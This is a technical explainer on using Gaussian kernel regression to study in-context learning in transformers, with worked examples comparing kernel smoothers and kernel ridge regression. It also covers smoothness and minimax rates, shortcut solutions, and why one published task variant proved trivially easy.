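# Gaussian kernel regression as a test of in-context learning: smoothness, locality and shortcut solutions

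## In-context learning on sampled functions, and what Gaussian kernel regression is

A model learns in context when it uses examples in its input to make predictions on a new task, with no change to its weights. For example, a large language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually translate the fourth, although nobody trained it separately for that task. Language tasks make it hard to find out how the model computes its answer, because the training text may contain the same task many times, and nobody can write down the best possible answer to compare with the model's. Some researchers therefore study a much smaller problem, in which the model receives points from an unknown mathematical function and must predict the function's value at another point. Gaussian kernel regression is a version of this problem in which the functions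 are smooth and curved.

### Drawing functions and building prompts

The design comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022). In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, they trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, from scratch on only numbers.

To make one training sequence, a program first draws a function f from some chosen family. For linear functions of 20 variables, that means drawing 20 coefficients from a normal distribution. The program then draws inputs x₁, x₂ and so on independently from a fixed distribution, computes a label y = f(x) for each (many later experiments add a little random noise), and lines everything up:

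(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁)

The pairs are the context, and the unpaired input at the end is the query. Each x is a vector, and each y is a single number that the program pads with zeros to the length of x. A learned linear map then converts each x and padded y into an embedding that the network can process. The prompt contains no text or instructions, so the network can rely only on the pairs and what it learned in training about functions of this sort.

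The training objective is squared error, at every length of context at once. Write M for the model and Pᵢ for the prompt that holds the first i pairs followed by the input xᵢ₊₁. The loss for one sequence is the average, over i = 0, 1, …, k, of

(M(Pᵢ) − yᵢ₊₁)²

A transformer of this kind is causal, meaning that its output at each position depends only on that position and the ones before it, so a single pass over the sequence produces all k + 1 predictions. At i = 0 the model has no examples, so its best prediction is the average over the whole family, which is usually zero. Each further pair narrows the possibilities. Plotting the error against i gives the learning curve, which is the main figure in many of these papers.

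Garg and colleagues trained a network of about 9.5 million parameters, built like OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences. Each sequence used a newly drawn function, for a total of 32 million. They then froze the weights and tested the model on functions that had not occurred in training. Because no function recurs, it helps to learn a general procedure for getting from pairs to a prediction, but not to store individual functions. On linear functions, the trained model's error came close to that of least squares, the textbook method.

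The test functions are new only in a narrow sense, though. They come from the same family as the training functions, and their inputs come from the same distribution. A low error could therefore also come from a shortcut, a rule simpler than the best predictor that scores well on the test distribution but fails when the inputs or functions change.

Networks differ in how they carry the pairs forward to the query. A transformer uses attention. At each position, it computes a matching score with every earlier position, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those positions according to the weights. All k pairs are still available for comparison when the query arrives, but computation grows with the square of the sequence length. A recurrent model instead keeps a running state of fixed size. In a state space model,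 for instance, each new item u changes the state s according to sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B uₜ, and the output is C sₜ. Memory use stays constant as the prompt grows, but the pairs have to go into the state before the query arrives, which is awkward for any method that starts from the distance between the query and each example. Mamba, a state space model from 2023, lets A, B and C vary with the current item, so the network can keep some items and drop others. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, trained it on four of the function families from 2022 and got errors comparable to a transformer's, while S4, an older model with fixed A, B and C, did much worse than least squares on linear functions. They also point out that the examples are a set, not a sequence. Shuffling them leaves the right answer unchanged, but may change a recurrent model's answer.

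### The Gaussian kernel and its bandwidth

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / (2h²))

where ‖x − x'‖ is the ordinary distance between the two inputs. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter h is the bandwidth, and it sets the scale of the fall: the similarity is 0.61 at a distance of h, 0.14 at 2h and 0.01 at 3h. Some authors call the same formula the squared-exponential kernel or the radial basis function (RBF) kernel.

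Random functions can be drawn from a Gaussian process, or GP, which is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The covariance of f(x) and f(x') is the kernel value k(x, x'). With the Gaussian kernel and a mean of zero, every value has variance 1, values at neighbouring inputs are nearly equal, and values at inputs many bandwidths apart are practically independent. The kernel must be positive definite, meaning that no weighted sum of function values can have a negative variance. The Gaussian kernel meets this condition, and Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) note in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that functions drawn with it are infinitely differentiable with probability one.

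A prompt needs only a few dozen of a function's values, so the program never computes the whole function. It draws the inputs first, fills a matrix K with the kernel values of all pairs of inputs, factorises it as K = LLᵀ, and multiplies L by a list of independent standard normal numbers. The result is an exact draw of the function's values at those inputs. Kanagawa's group remarked in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), an earlier version of the monograph, that theoretical texts tend to lose sight of how concrete this procedure is. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) run an experiment of typical size in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*. They draw up to 40 context examples in five dimensions with h = 1 and add label noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise variance is 0.0025 and the signal variance (the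 variance of the noiseless target) is 1, so the labels are nearly clean.

The bandwidth's effect is easiest to see in one dimension. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) describes one way to measure how wiggly a random function is, which is to count how often its graph climbs through a given level. For the level zero, the expected number of upward crossings per unit of length is (1/2π)·√(−k''(0)/k(0)), where k now stands for the kernel as a function of distance. For the Gaussian kernel, k''(0) is −1/h², so the expected number is 1/(2πh). Downward crossings are equally common, so a function on the interval from −1 to 1 crosses zero 2/(πh) times on average.

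| Bandwidth h | Correlation of f at points 0.5 apart | Correlation of f(−1) and f(1) | Expected zero crossings on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

Changing h gives the model a very different problem, even though the formula and code stay the same. At h = 0.1 the graph swings back and forth across the interval, and an example is informative only about its immediate surroundings. The typical function at h = 3 is a gentle slope or a shallow arc at some random height, and one example is informative about a good deal of the whole function.

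### What "kernel regression" refers to

"Gaussian kernel regression" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the Gaussian formula appears in all of them. Two are ways of predicting, and the other is a kind of function to be learned. Kanagawa and colleagues warn against confusing positive definite kernels with the smoothing kernels of nonparametric statistics, which need not be positive definite. The Gaussian is both, so readers can't tell from the formula alone which method an author means.

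**The kernel smoother**, which Nadaraya and Watson proposed independently in 1964, is a weighted average of the context labels. For a query q it predicts

Σᵢ k(xᵢ, q) yᵢ / Σᵢ k(xᵢ, q)

Each label gets a weight in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query, and the division makes the weights sum to one. The calculation involves no comparison among the context inputs themselves. If the same example occurs twice in the prompt, it simply counts double. (Softmax attention can compute an average of exactly this form.)

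**Kernel ridge regression**, or KRR, places a Gaussian bump on every context input and adds the bumps up with suitable coefficients. Its prediction is Σᵢ wᵢ k(xᵢ, q), and the coefficients w solve the linear system

(K + λI)w = y

Here K is the matrix of kernel values among the context inputs, I is the identity matrix, y is the list of labels and λ controls how closely the curve must follow the labels. For each example, the system requires that the sum of all the bumps at xᵢ, plus λwᵢ, equal yᵢ. With λ = 0, the curve must pass through every label. A positive λ lets it miss by λwᵢ, which is sensible when the labels are noisy. Because the bumps overlap, the coefficients depend on one another, and solving the system corrects for the overlap. Two copies of an example now split the coefficient between them.

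One can reach this formula by looking for the function that fits the labels well while staying smooth, with λ as the price of roughness. The other route is through probability, and it explains why the GP version of the task is so attractive. Suppose that f really is a draw from a GP with kernel k and mean zero, and that each label is f(x) plus independent normal noise of variance σ². Then the labels and the unknown value f(q) are jointly normal. The labels have covariance matrix K + σ²I, and their covariances with f(q) form the vector k(q) with entries k(xᵢ, q). The standard rule for the mean of one normal variable given others yields

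k(q)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

and this is KRR with λ = σ². In the language of GPs it is the posterior mean. Since the conditional mean has the smallest expected squared error of all predictors, linear or not, no network of any size can beat this formula on average over such functions. Kanagawa and colleagues trace the equivalence to work by Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. It needs the right kernel, the right bandwidth and the right noise level. KRR with the wrong h is just another predictor.

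Conventions differ between papers, so they need checking before numbers are compared. Yan and colleagues use the ones given here. In the monograph by Kanagawa and colleagues, the kernel is exp(−‖x − x'‖²/γ²), so the bandwidth γ is √2 times h for the same function. The linear system there contains K + nλI, where n is the number of examples, so the matching condition is λ = σ²/n. With 40 examples, the values of λ under the two conventions differ by a factor of 40.

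**A sum of Gaussian bumps as the target** is the remaining meaning. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing In-Context Learning*, apply the name "Gaussian kernel regression" to the function that the model has to learn:

f(x) = Σⱼ βⱼ exp(−‖x − cⱼ‖² / (2h²))

The sum runs over 20 centres cⱼ, and both the centres and the weights βⱼ are drawn at random for each task. The labels carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The prompt contains only pairs (x, y), so the model has no direct access to the centres. The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the setup. In one, h = 1, the centres are uniform on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ and the inputs are normally distributed. In the other, h = 1.5, the centres are normally distributed and the inputs are uniform on the cube. It is not clear which setup produced the published curves, which is a significant gap because the bandwidth matters so much.

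KRR is not the best predictor for this target, even though the target closely resembles a KRR predictor with hidden centres in place of the context inputs. If the centres were known, only the 20 coefficients would need estimating, which Bayesian linear regression does optimally. When they are unknown, the best predictor has to average over every possible placement of the centres, and no short formula exists for that. The length scale also changes. When the centres spread evenly over a region much wider than h, the covariance between f(x) and f(x') is a Gaussian of bandwidth √2·h. The gap between a model and the matching KRR predictor therefore measures the model's distance from the optimum on GP functions, but on sums of bumps KRR is only a reasonable reference point.

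*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) describes a fourth use. It replaces the neural network with kernel regression over many training prompts, where the kernel compares whole prompts and the tasks are linear functions. As the number of training prompts grows, this learner first predicts well on new linear functions and only later memorises the finite pool of training functions. It does both with fixed features, without learning any internal representation.

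### A two-point example

A small example lets us work out the difference between the smoother and KRR by hand. The context has two noiseless points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), the bandwidth is h = 1, and the task is to predict the value at 1.5.

Both methods begin with the same similarities. The query is 1.5 away from the input 0, which gives exp(−1.125) = 0.325, and 0.5 away from the input 1, which gives exp(−0.125) = 0.882. The kernel smoother divides and is done:

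(0.325 × 0 + 0.882 × 1) / (0.325 + 0.882) = 0.73

KRR also needs the similarity between the two context inputs, exp(−0.5) = 0.607. With λ = 0 the system is

w₁ + 0.607 w₂ = 0
0.607 w₁ + w₂ = 1

and its solution is w₁ = −0.96, w₂ = 1.58. The negative coefficient has a simple cause. The bump at 1 has height 1.58, and by the time it reaches the input 0 it is still 0.96 high. The label there is 0, so the bump at 0 has to take away 0.96. At the query the two bumps add up to

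−0.96 × 0.325 + 1.58 × 0.882 = 1.08

which is higher than any label in the context. In effect KRR has followed the upward trend from 0 to 1 a little further. The curve tops out at about 1.10 near x = 1.35 and then comes down again.

The smoother could not have produced that number, because its weights are positive and sum to one. Its prediction therefore always lies between the smallest and largest labels in the context, for any bandwidth and query. KRR has no such limit. Its prediction at 1.5 can be rewritten as a combination of labels, −0.33 y₁ + 1.08 y₂, in which one weight is negative and the other is above one. (These label weights are not the bump coefficients w, although papers may call either of them "weights".) The label weights also don't have to sum to one. If both labels were 1, KRR would give each a weight of 0.55 halfway between the points and predict 1.10, while the smoother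 would predict exactly 1.

The two predictors part ways elsewhere too.

| Query | Kernel smoother | KRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

At the context inputs, KRR returns the labels, while the smoother blurs each label with its neighbour. The two differ more far from the data. At input 4, both similarities are tiny, but the smoother divides one tiny number by another, so its prediction is close to the label of the nearer point. KRR does no such division, so its prediction falls back to zero, the mean of the process, as its bumps die away. Noise also pulls the KRR prediction towards zero. With λ = 0.0025, which matches the noise in the experiments of Yan and colleagues, the prediction at 1.5 is still 1.08. If the noise were as strong as the signal (λ = 1), it would drop to 0.43.

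With the inputs still at 0 and 1 and the query at 1.5, the expected squared error over functions drawn from the GP with h = 1 can be computed exactly. It is 1 for always predicting zero, 0.38 for the smoother and 0.15 for KRR. The smoother can also use a bandwidth different from h. As its bandwidth shrinks, nearly all the weight moves to the nearer point, so the smoother approaches copying that point's label and its error falls to 0.24, the lowest it can reach with any bandwidth in this configuration. Copying one label therefore achieves most of KRR's reduction in error over predicting zero, without solving a linear system.

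A single function won't reliably distinguish the two rules. Given the labels 0 and 1, the true value at 1.5 has a standard deviation of 0.39 around 1.08, so a value of 0.73 would not be unusual. To find out which rule a trained model follows, an experimenter has to average over many functions, or compare the model's outputs with each rule's predictions at a query like 4, where the predictions differ by almost 1.

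## Why smooth functions are a useful test, and what counts as a shortcut

Many experiments on in-context learning use linear functions, which a model can learn completely from a small number of examples. A linear function of 20 variables is determined by its 20 coefficients. If the coefficients and inputs are standard normal and the labels have no noise, the best achievable squared error after i examples is 20 − i, which reaches zero at the twentieth example. For functions drawn from a Gaussian process with the Gaussian kernel, *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) points out that the unknown is infinite-dimensional, so no finite vector can hold it. Further examples keep improving the prediction, and there is no fixed number after which the model has nothing left to learn about the function.

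Decision trees and small neural networks, which Garg and colleagues also used as targets, are nonlinear too, but there is no convenient formula for the best predictor on them. GP functions have one, and it comes with its own expected error. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, chose GP regression for their theory because of this. For the noiseless value at a query q, the smallest possible expected squared error is

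v(q) = 1 − k(q)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(q)

and a noisy test label adds σ². The context labels do not appear in the formula. An experimenter can therefore compute the floor for any prompt from the positions of the inputs alone, then average over many prompts to get the best possible learning curve. With a single noiseless example at distance r from the query, the floor is 1 − exp(−r²/h²), which is 0.22 at half a bandwidth, 0.63 at one bandwidth and 0.98 at two. Only the ratio r/h matters, so the experimenter can make the task harder by shrinking h or by adding dimensions, which spreads random inputs farther apart.

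The formula requires inputs that are independent of the function. A fixed input distribution guarantees this, but a designer can break it by accident, for instance by drawing a new h for every task and scaling the inputs in proportion to it. The spread of the inputs then reveals h. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, analysed this kind of dependence in networks that output predictive distributions. Even the position of the query is then evidence about the task, and a network they trained on a small solvable case used it. The effect disappears when the inputs are independent of the function.

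### Measuring smoothness

The simplest definition of smoothness limits how steep a function can be. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L ‖x − x'‖

for every pair of inputs. If L = 2 and the nearest example is 0.1 away, its noiseless label is off by at most 0.2.

Hölder smoothness turns this into a scale with a degree β. For β up to 1, the condition is |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ M ‖x − x'‖^β. Lipschitz functions have β = 1, and √|x|, which is infinitely steep at zero, has β = 1/2. For larger β, let m be the largest whole number strictly below β. The function must have derivatives up to order m, and the derivatives of order m must satisfy the inequality with exponent β − m. For β = 2, this means the slope itself is Lipschitz. *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with C^{s,λ} Targets* (Lai and Sun, 2026) combines the same conditions into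 one number, the Hölder norm. This norm is the larger of two numbers, the largest absolute value reached by f or any of its derivatives up to order m, and the smallest constant M that works for all the derivatives of order m.

A function drawn from a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel has derivatives of every order, so on a bounded region it satisfies the Hölder condition for every β. The bandwidth h still affects the constant M. In one dimension, the function's slope has a standard deviation of 1/h and its second derivative has a standard deviation of √3/h², which are 10 and 173 at h = 0.1. A function can therefore be infinitely smooth on the Hölder scale and still vary too quickly to estimate well from a few dozen examples.

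The kernel supplies its own measure. For a function made of bumps, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x), the squared kernel norm is

‖f‖ₖ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Kanagawa and colleagues describe the norm ‖f‖ₖ as capturing both a function's size and its roughness. The KRR curve through (0, 0) and (1, 1) with h = 1 has a squared norm of 1.58. Moving the second point to (0.1, 1) makes the curve climb ten times as steeply and raises the squared norm to 100.5. The norm also limits steepness, because f is Lipschitz with constant ‖f‖ₖ/h. KRR uses the norm to penalise roughness, choosing the function that minimises the sum of squared misfits plus λ‖f‖ₖ².

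Functions drawn from the GP have infinite kernel norm. If f is the vector of a draw's values at n inputs, the smoothest curve through those values has squared norm fᵀK⁻¹f. This averages exactly n, so it grows without limit as n increases. KRR's prediction from a finite context always has a finite norm, and in this sense it is smoother than the function it predicts.

### How fast the error can fall

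Suppose that all we know about a function is that it is β-smooth in d dimensions, and we have n noisy examples. The minimax rate describes the smallest worst-case error that any predictor can guarantee. For squared error it is, up to a constant,

n^(−2β/(2β+d))

One can recover this rate by averaging the examples in a window of width b around the query. The window contains about n·bᵈ examples, so noise contributes about 1/(n·bᵈ) to the squared error. The function changes by about b^β within the window, which adds about b^(2β). (For β above 1, a plain average is generally too crude, and one fits a polynomial inside the window instead.) Widening the window reduces the first error but increases the second, and the two balance at b = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives the rate.

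| β | Rate, d = 1 | Examples needed for a tenth of the error | Rate, d = 20 | Examples needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−0.67) | 32 times as many | n^(−0.09) | 100 billion times as many |
| 2 | n^(−0.80) | 18 times as many | n^(−0.17) | 1 million times as many |
| 10 | n^(−0.95) | 11 times as many | n^(−0.50) | 100 times as many |

For β = 2, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux state in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that matching the accuracy reached with n₁ examples in one dimension requires on the order of n₁^((4+d)/5) examples in d dimensions. If 10 examples are enough in one dimension, about 63,000 are required when d = 20. They add that if the inputs lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, only the dimension of the surface matters.

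At realistic prompt lengths, smoothness does not remove the problem, even for a Gaussian-kernel draw, which has no upper limit on β. The exponent depends only on the ratio of d to β, so it improves as β grows, but to exploit a high β the predictor must fit a polynomial of high degree in every window. A quadratic has 3 coefficients in one dimension and 231 in twenty, while a polynomial of degree ten has 11 in one dimension and about 30 million in twenty. The better exponent therefore applies only once n is far larger than any prompt in these experiments. The rate also concerns the worst function in the class, while a GP experiment measures the average over draws, so the rate is a guide to how difficulty grows but can't replace v(q) as the benchmark.

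### A transformer that reaches the rate in context

In *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026) proved that a small transformer can reach the minimax rate from the examples in its prompt, for functions of any smoothness β above zero. They assume that each training sequence has its own β-smooth function on the unit cube, with values between −M and M, and that these functions may follow any distribution. The inputs are independent, with a density between two positive constants across the cube, and the noise has mean zero and absolute value at most 1. Training means choosing, from all transformers of a certain size, the one with the lowest average squared error on the training sequences.

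The proof rests on an explicit set of weights that makes the transformer carry out local polynomial regression:

1. Three blocks of layers compute the scaled offset (xᵢ − q)/b of each example from the query, together with a weight for the example. The weight comes from a kernel that is exactly zero outside a small neighbourhood, unlike the Gaussian.
2. Further blocks multiply the coordinates of the offsets together to form the terms of a polynomial (squares, products and so on).
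3. The remaining blocks run gradient descent on the weighted least-squares fit of that polynomial to the labels. Because the polynomial is centred on the query, its constant term is the prediction.

Each step of gradient descent typically shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor, and the error in the layers that approximate products falls just as quickly with depth. A depth proportional to log n is therefore enough to bring the transformer's expected error within a constant times 1/n of the exact method's. The number of parameters also grows only like log n.

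Earlier proofs needed much larger networks. Kim and colleagues (2024) had the transformer estimate the coefficients of a fixed set of wavelet functions, and Shen and colleagues (2025) had it compute a kernel smoother, which reaches the optimal rate only for β up to 1. The table compares the requirements at β = 1, leaving out logarithmic factors in the sequence counts.

| | Parameters, d = 1 | Parameters, d = 20 | Training sequences, d = 1 | Training sequences, d = 20 |
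|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ching and colleagues | log n | log n | n^0.67 | n^0.09 |
| Kim and colleagues | n^0.33 | n^0.91 | n^1.33 | n^1.91 |
| Shen and colleagues | n | n | n^2.33 | n^1.18 |

The newest result requires fewer training sequences in 20 dimensions than in one, but only because the best achievable error in 20 dimensions is so large that a roughly trained network already matches it.

Lai and Sun, by contrast, study ordinary regression, where training fits the weights to one particular function. Their transformers reach the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, but the parameter count grows as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of about 0.83 for β = 2 and 20 input dimensions. Those weights have to store the function, whereas in the in-context setting the function stays in the prompt and the weights only have to store the procedure.

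Ching's theorem applies to a network with the lowest training loss, or close to it, but does not guarantee that gradient-based training will find one. The main proof uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax; a softmax version needs on the order of log² n layers. A standard GP experiment also violates the theorem's assumptions, because normal noise is unbounded and no single bound M holds for all GP draws.

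The theorem also does not identify the method that a trained network uses. In a simulation with three input dimensions and 15 to 35 examples, the group trained a 12-block transformer on 32 million sequences and compared it with a local cubic fit tuned by cross-validation. Both errors fell similarly as the number of examples grew, but the transformer's was lower. A cubic in three variables has 20 coefficients, so the local fit was short of data and needed a ridge penalty. The transformer probably benefited from having learned which functions were likely, which the local fit did not know. If so, it was not using the local polynomial regression in the proof.

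### Smoothness and locality

Smoothness is a property of the function and locality is a property of the predictor, so either can occur without the other. People conflate them because smoothness makes nearby examples informative. A predictor that copies the nearest example's label is completely local, but its output jumps wherever the nearest example changes. A least-squares line is smooth but not local, because the examples farthest from the centre of the data have the most influence on its slope.

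KRR can behave either way. In the earlier example with inputs 0 and 1 and a query at 1.5, the label weights at h = 1 were −0.33 and 1.08. As h grows, they approach −0.5 and 1.5, the weights given by the straight line through the two points. As h shrinks, both weights go to zero, and the weight on the farther example does so much faster. The best predictor for a GP task is therefore local when the bandwidth is short compared with the spread of the examples, and close to a global polynomial fit when it is long.

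*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) explains why a predictor that keeps improving with more data must eventually become local. Prior-data fitted networks are transformers trained on simulated data sets and then frozen, as in the GP task. Nagler treats the frozen network as a fixed formula and splits its error into variance, which comes from the random choice of examples, and bias, which remains after averaging over possible contexts. The variance vanishes if each example has little enough influence. A one-layer softmax transformer meets this condition whatever its weights, because the attention on any one example shrinks as the context grows.

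Bias is harder to remove. If two functions agree near the query and differ everywhere else, a predictor that converges to the truth on both must give the same answer for both in the limit, so labels far from the query cannot matter. By Nagler's theorem, if the labels outside a neighbourhood that shrinks as n grows are replaced with labels from another function in the class, the effect on such a predictor's output vanishes. This locality is necessary but not sufficient for removing bias, since a model that always predicts zero also has it.

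One layer of softmax attention does not become local in this sense. It gives more weight to examples similar to the query, but with a fixed sharpness, so distant examples keep a share of the weight however long the context gets. Nagler checked the consequences on TabPFN, a deeper transformer for classifying rows of tables, trained on data sets of at most 1,023 examples. On simulated data with five inputs, the variance fell in proportion to 1/n, but the bias stopped falling at around n = 1,000. When he gave the network only the examples nearest to the query, 22 out of 1,000 under his formula, the bias kept falling beyond that point, though the variance was slightly higher.

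The argument requires a class containing functions that agree on one region and differ elsewhere. Linear functions can't do this and, strictly speaking, neither can functions drawn with the Gaussian kernel. With probability one, these draws equal their Taylor series, so their values on any small region determine them everywhere. The theorem therefore applies to networks that should handle arbitrary smooth functions, but it does not require a network to ignore distant labels if the network only has to be right on these draws.

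### The limits of local kernels

Bengio and his co-authors studied predictors of the form b + Σᵢ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where k is a Gaussian kernel and the xᵢ are training examples. These include KRR. Along any straight line, a predictor with n Gaussians has at most 2n zeros, so if a good predictor must change sign 2n times along some line, it needs at least n Gaussians and hence at least n examples. Their most extreme case is parity, which is 1 if a string of d bits has an even number of ones and −1 otherwise. Getting every string right with Gaussians of equal width centred on the strings takes at least 2^(d−1) of them, or 524,288 for 20 bits. Yet parity can be computed in one line of code, and 21 Gaussians would be enough for 20 bits if their centres could lie elsewhere. Bengio and his co-authors conclude that a method relying on smoothness alone needs examples in proportion to how often the function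 rises and falls, even when the function has a very short description.

A GP draw with a small bandwidth also has many ups and downs, but it typically has no short description for a learner to find. The best predictor for the task is a Gaussian kernel machine, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a model can only do kernel prediction or could also discover a rule like parity.

### When comparing the query with its neighbours is a shortcut

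Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, contrast a shortcut, which fails when the data change systematically, with the intended solution, which still works. In their toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, which showed only when it was tested on images with the shapes moved, because position still gave the right answer on new images of the original kind.

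For linear functions, Mittal and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can answer a query. It can infer the coefficients and apply them, or it can average the labels of context inputs similar to the query. If f(x) = 2x and the context has many examples between −1 and 1, averaging the labels of the closest ones works well inside that range. At x = 3, the right answer is 6, but an average of the labels can't exceed 2. Averaging is a shortcut here because the examples determine the function everywhere, and this method doesn't use that information.

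On GP functions the best predictor itself starts from the similarities k(xᵢ, q), so comparing the query with its neighbours belongs to the solution. Mittal's group accordingly expected ordinary transformers to do better on GP tasks than a variant that must first compress the context into a short vector. The shortcut is to stop after the comparison, by copying or averaging labels without correcting for overlap between examples or returning to zero far from the data. The expected squared errors with one noiseless example show how little this may cost:

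| Distance to the example | Copy its label | Best predictor | Predict zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5h | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1 |
| h | 0.79 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 2h | 1.73 | 0.98 | 1 |

If most test queries have an example within half a bandwidth, a model that copies the nearest example's value will score almost as well as one that has learned the full solution. When the nearest example is two bandwidths away, copying is much worse than predicting zero.

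This suggests testing a model by moving the inputs while still drawing the functions from the same GP. The KRR formula stays optimal wherever the inputs lie, so we know the best prediction for every altered prompt. When Mittal and colleagues drew queries with three times the usual standard deviation, all their models became much less accurate on the synthetic regression tasks. On GP functions, the raw error would be misleading because even the best predictor's error rises towards 1 far from the context, so the model's output has to be compared with KRR's output on the same prompt.

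Changing the functions requires more care, because KRR with h = 1 is no longer the best predictor when the new functions have h = 0.3. Even a network that had learned it perfectly would lose accuracy, so the fair comparison is with KRR at the training bandwidth. A network that departs from KRR on altered prompts has not necessarily learned to copy or average, since it may approximate KRR only over the range of inputs used in training.

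## How dimension, bandwidth and spacing can make the task trivial

If an experimenter chooses a dimension, bandwidth and example spacing that are badly matched, a simple rule such as predicting zero, copying a neighbour or fitting a straight line may be close to optimal. We can then infer little from a low error about what a network has learned. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem in 2025 with their first version of Gaussian kernel regression, on which models had almost no error, with or without training.

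### A version that needed no training

Their target is the noisy sum of 20 Gaussian bumps, and they trained four architectures on it with a curriculum that starts with easier prompts. At first, only 5 of the 20 input coordinates varied, with the rest set to zero, and each prompt held 11 points. Every 2,000 steps they added one coordinate and two points, up to 20 coordinates and 41 points. This increase takes 30,000 steps, leaving 20,000 of the default 50,000 for the full task.

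These numbers match the linear-regression settings in the *in context learning* code that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues released with their 2022 paper. The network sizes match too (12 layers, 8 attention heads, embeddings of length 256), so Liu's group probably built on that code.

Liu and colleagues give no formula for the version of the task that proved too easy, which they call a "bare" Gaussian kernel formulation. They report that its evaluation error was near zero "regardless of training". They attribute this to densely clustered context inputs, which let a model predict accurately by smoothing over neighbouring points without learning anything about the function as a whole. They fixed the task by adding a linear readout on top of the kernel similarities, so that the model had to learn a weighted combination of Gaussian bumps. The weights βⱼ in their published formula are presumably this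 readout.

After the repair, the error curves were closer to what was expected, but they were unstable. The transformer's average error was lower than that of a baseline that always predicts zero, and it fell slightly with more examples, but it spiked above the baseline at several context lengths. The error declined more steadily with longer prompts. Liu and colleagues attributed the instability to the sensitivity of Gaussian kernels to how the inputs are arranged.

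However, dense examples can't explain why an untrained network scores well. To smooth over the query's neighbours, a network has to compare the query with the context inputs and use the labels of the closest ones, which random weights don't do. An untrained network can score well only if the labels happen to be close to its outputs, so the first thing to check is how large the labels are.

### The size of the target

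Liu and colleagues do not report the signal variance of their task, so the figures below are this report's calculations from their stated settings.

The weights βⱼ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, so the cross terms between different bumps average out. That leaves

Var f(x) = 20 · E[k(x, c)²] = 20 · E[exp(−‖x − c‖² / h²)]

where the average runs over inputs x and centres c. The squared distance is a sum over coordinates and the coordinates are independent, so the average is a one-dimensional average a raised to the power d. Take the version of the settings with h = 1.5, inputs uniform on [−1, 1]ᵈ and standard normal centres. Averaging over the centre first gives

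(1 + 2/h²)^(−1/2) · exp(−x² / (h² + 2)) = 0.728 · exp(−x²/4.25)

and averaging over x multiplies 0.728 by 0.927. The result is a = 0.674, and the signal variance is 20 · 0.674ᵈ.

Each extra dimension therefore removes about a third of the signal. Under the paper's other settings (h = 1, normal inputs, uniform centres), a is 0.519 and the signal falls faster.

| Dimension d | h = 1.5, inputs on [−1, 1]ᵈ | The same with doubled inputs | h = 1, normal inputs |
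|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.052 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.0076 | 0.00014 | 0.00004 |
| 50 | 0.00000006 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |

The noise variance is 0.01 throughout. At d = 20, where the curriculum ends, the signal is smaller than the noise under both versions. At d = 50, one of the evaluation dimensions Liu and colleagues list, the labels are almost entirely noise. This happens because distances grow with dimension while the width of the bumps stays fixed, so nearly every input lies far out on the tail of every bump.

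We can only guess what the bare version looked like at d = 20, but the likely candidates are all nearly constant. With h = 1.5, a single unweighted bump has a root-mean-square value of 0.019. An unweighted sum of 20 bumps averages 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.085. A model can get a small squared error on either by learning to output a single constant.

Even an untrained network may look good on such a task because of how the error is plotted. With the standard initialisation in Garg's code, a new network's output has a variance of about 1/3, which isn't negligible. But the plotting code of Garg and colleagues divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, d, for most tasks, then draws an axis from −0.1 to 1.25. The division makes sense for linear functions whose variance equals d. If Liu's group kept it, an untrained network at d = 20 would appear at about 0.02, and one that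 always outputs zero would appear at about 0.001 on the weighted task. The division alone is a partial explanation, because it would shrink the error of predicting zero on a target with variance 1 to 0.05.

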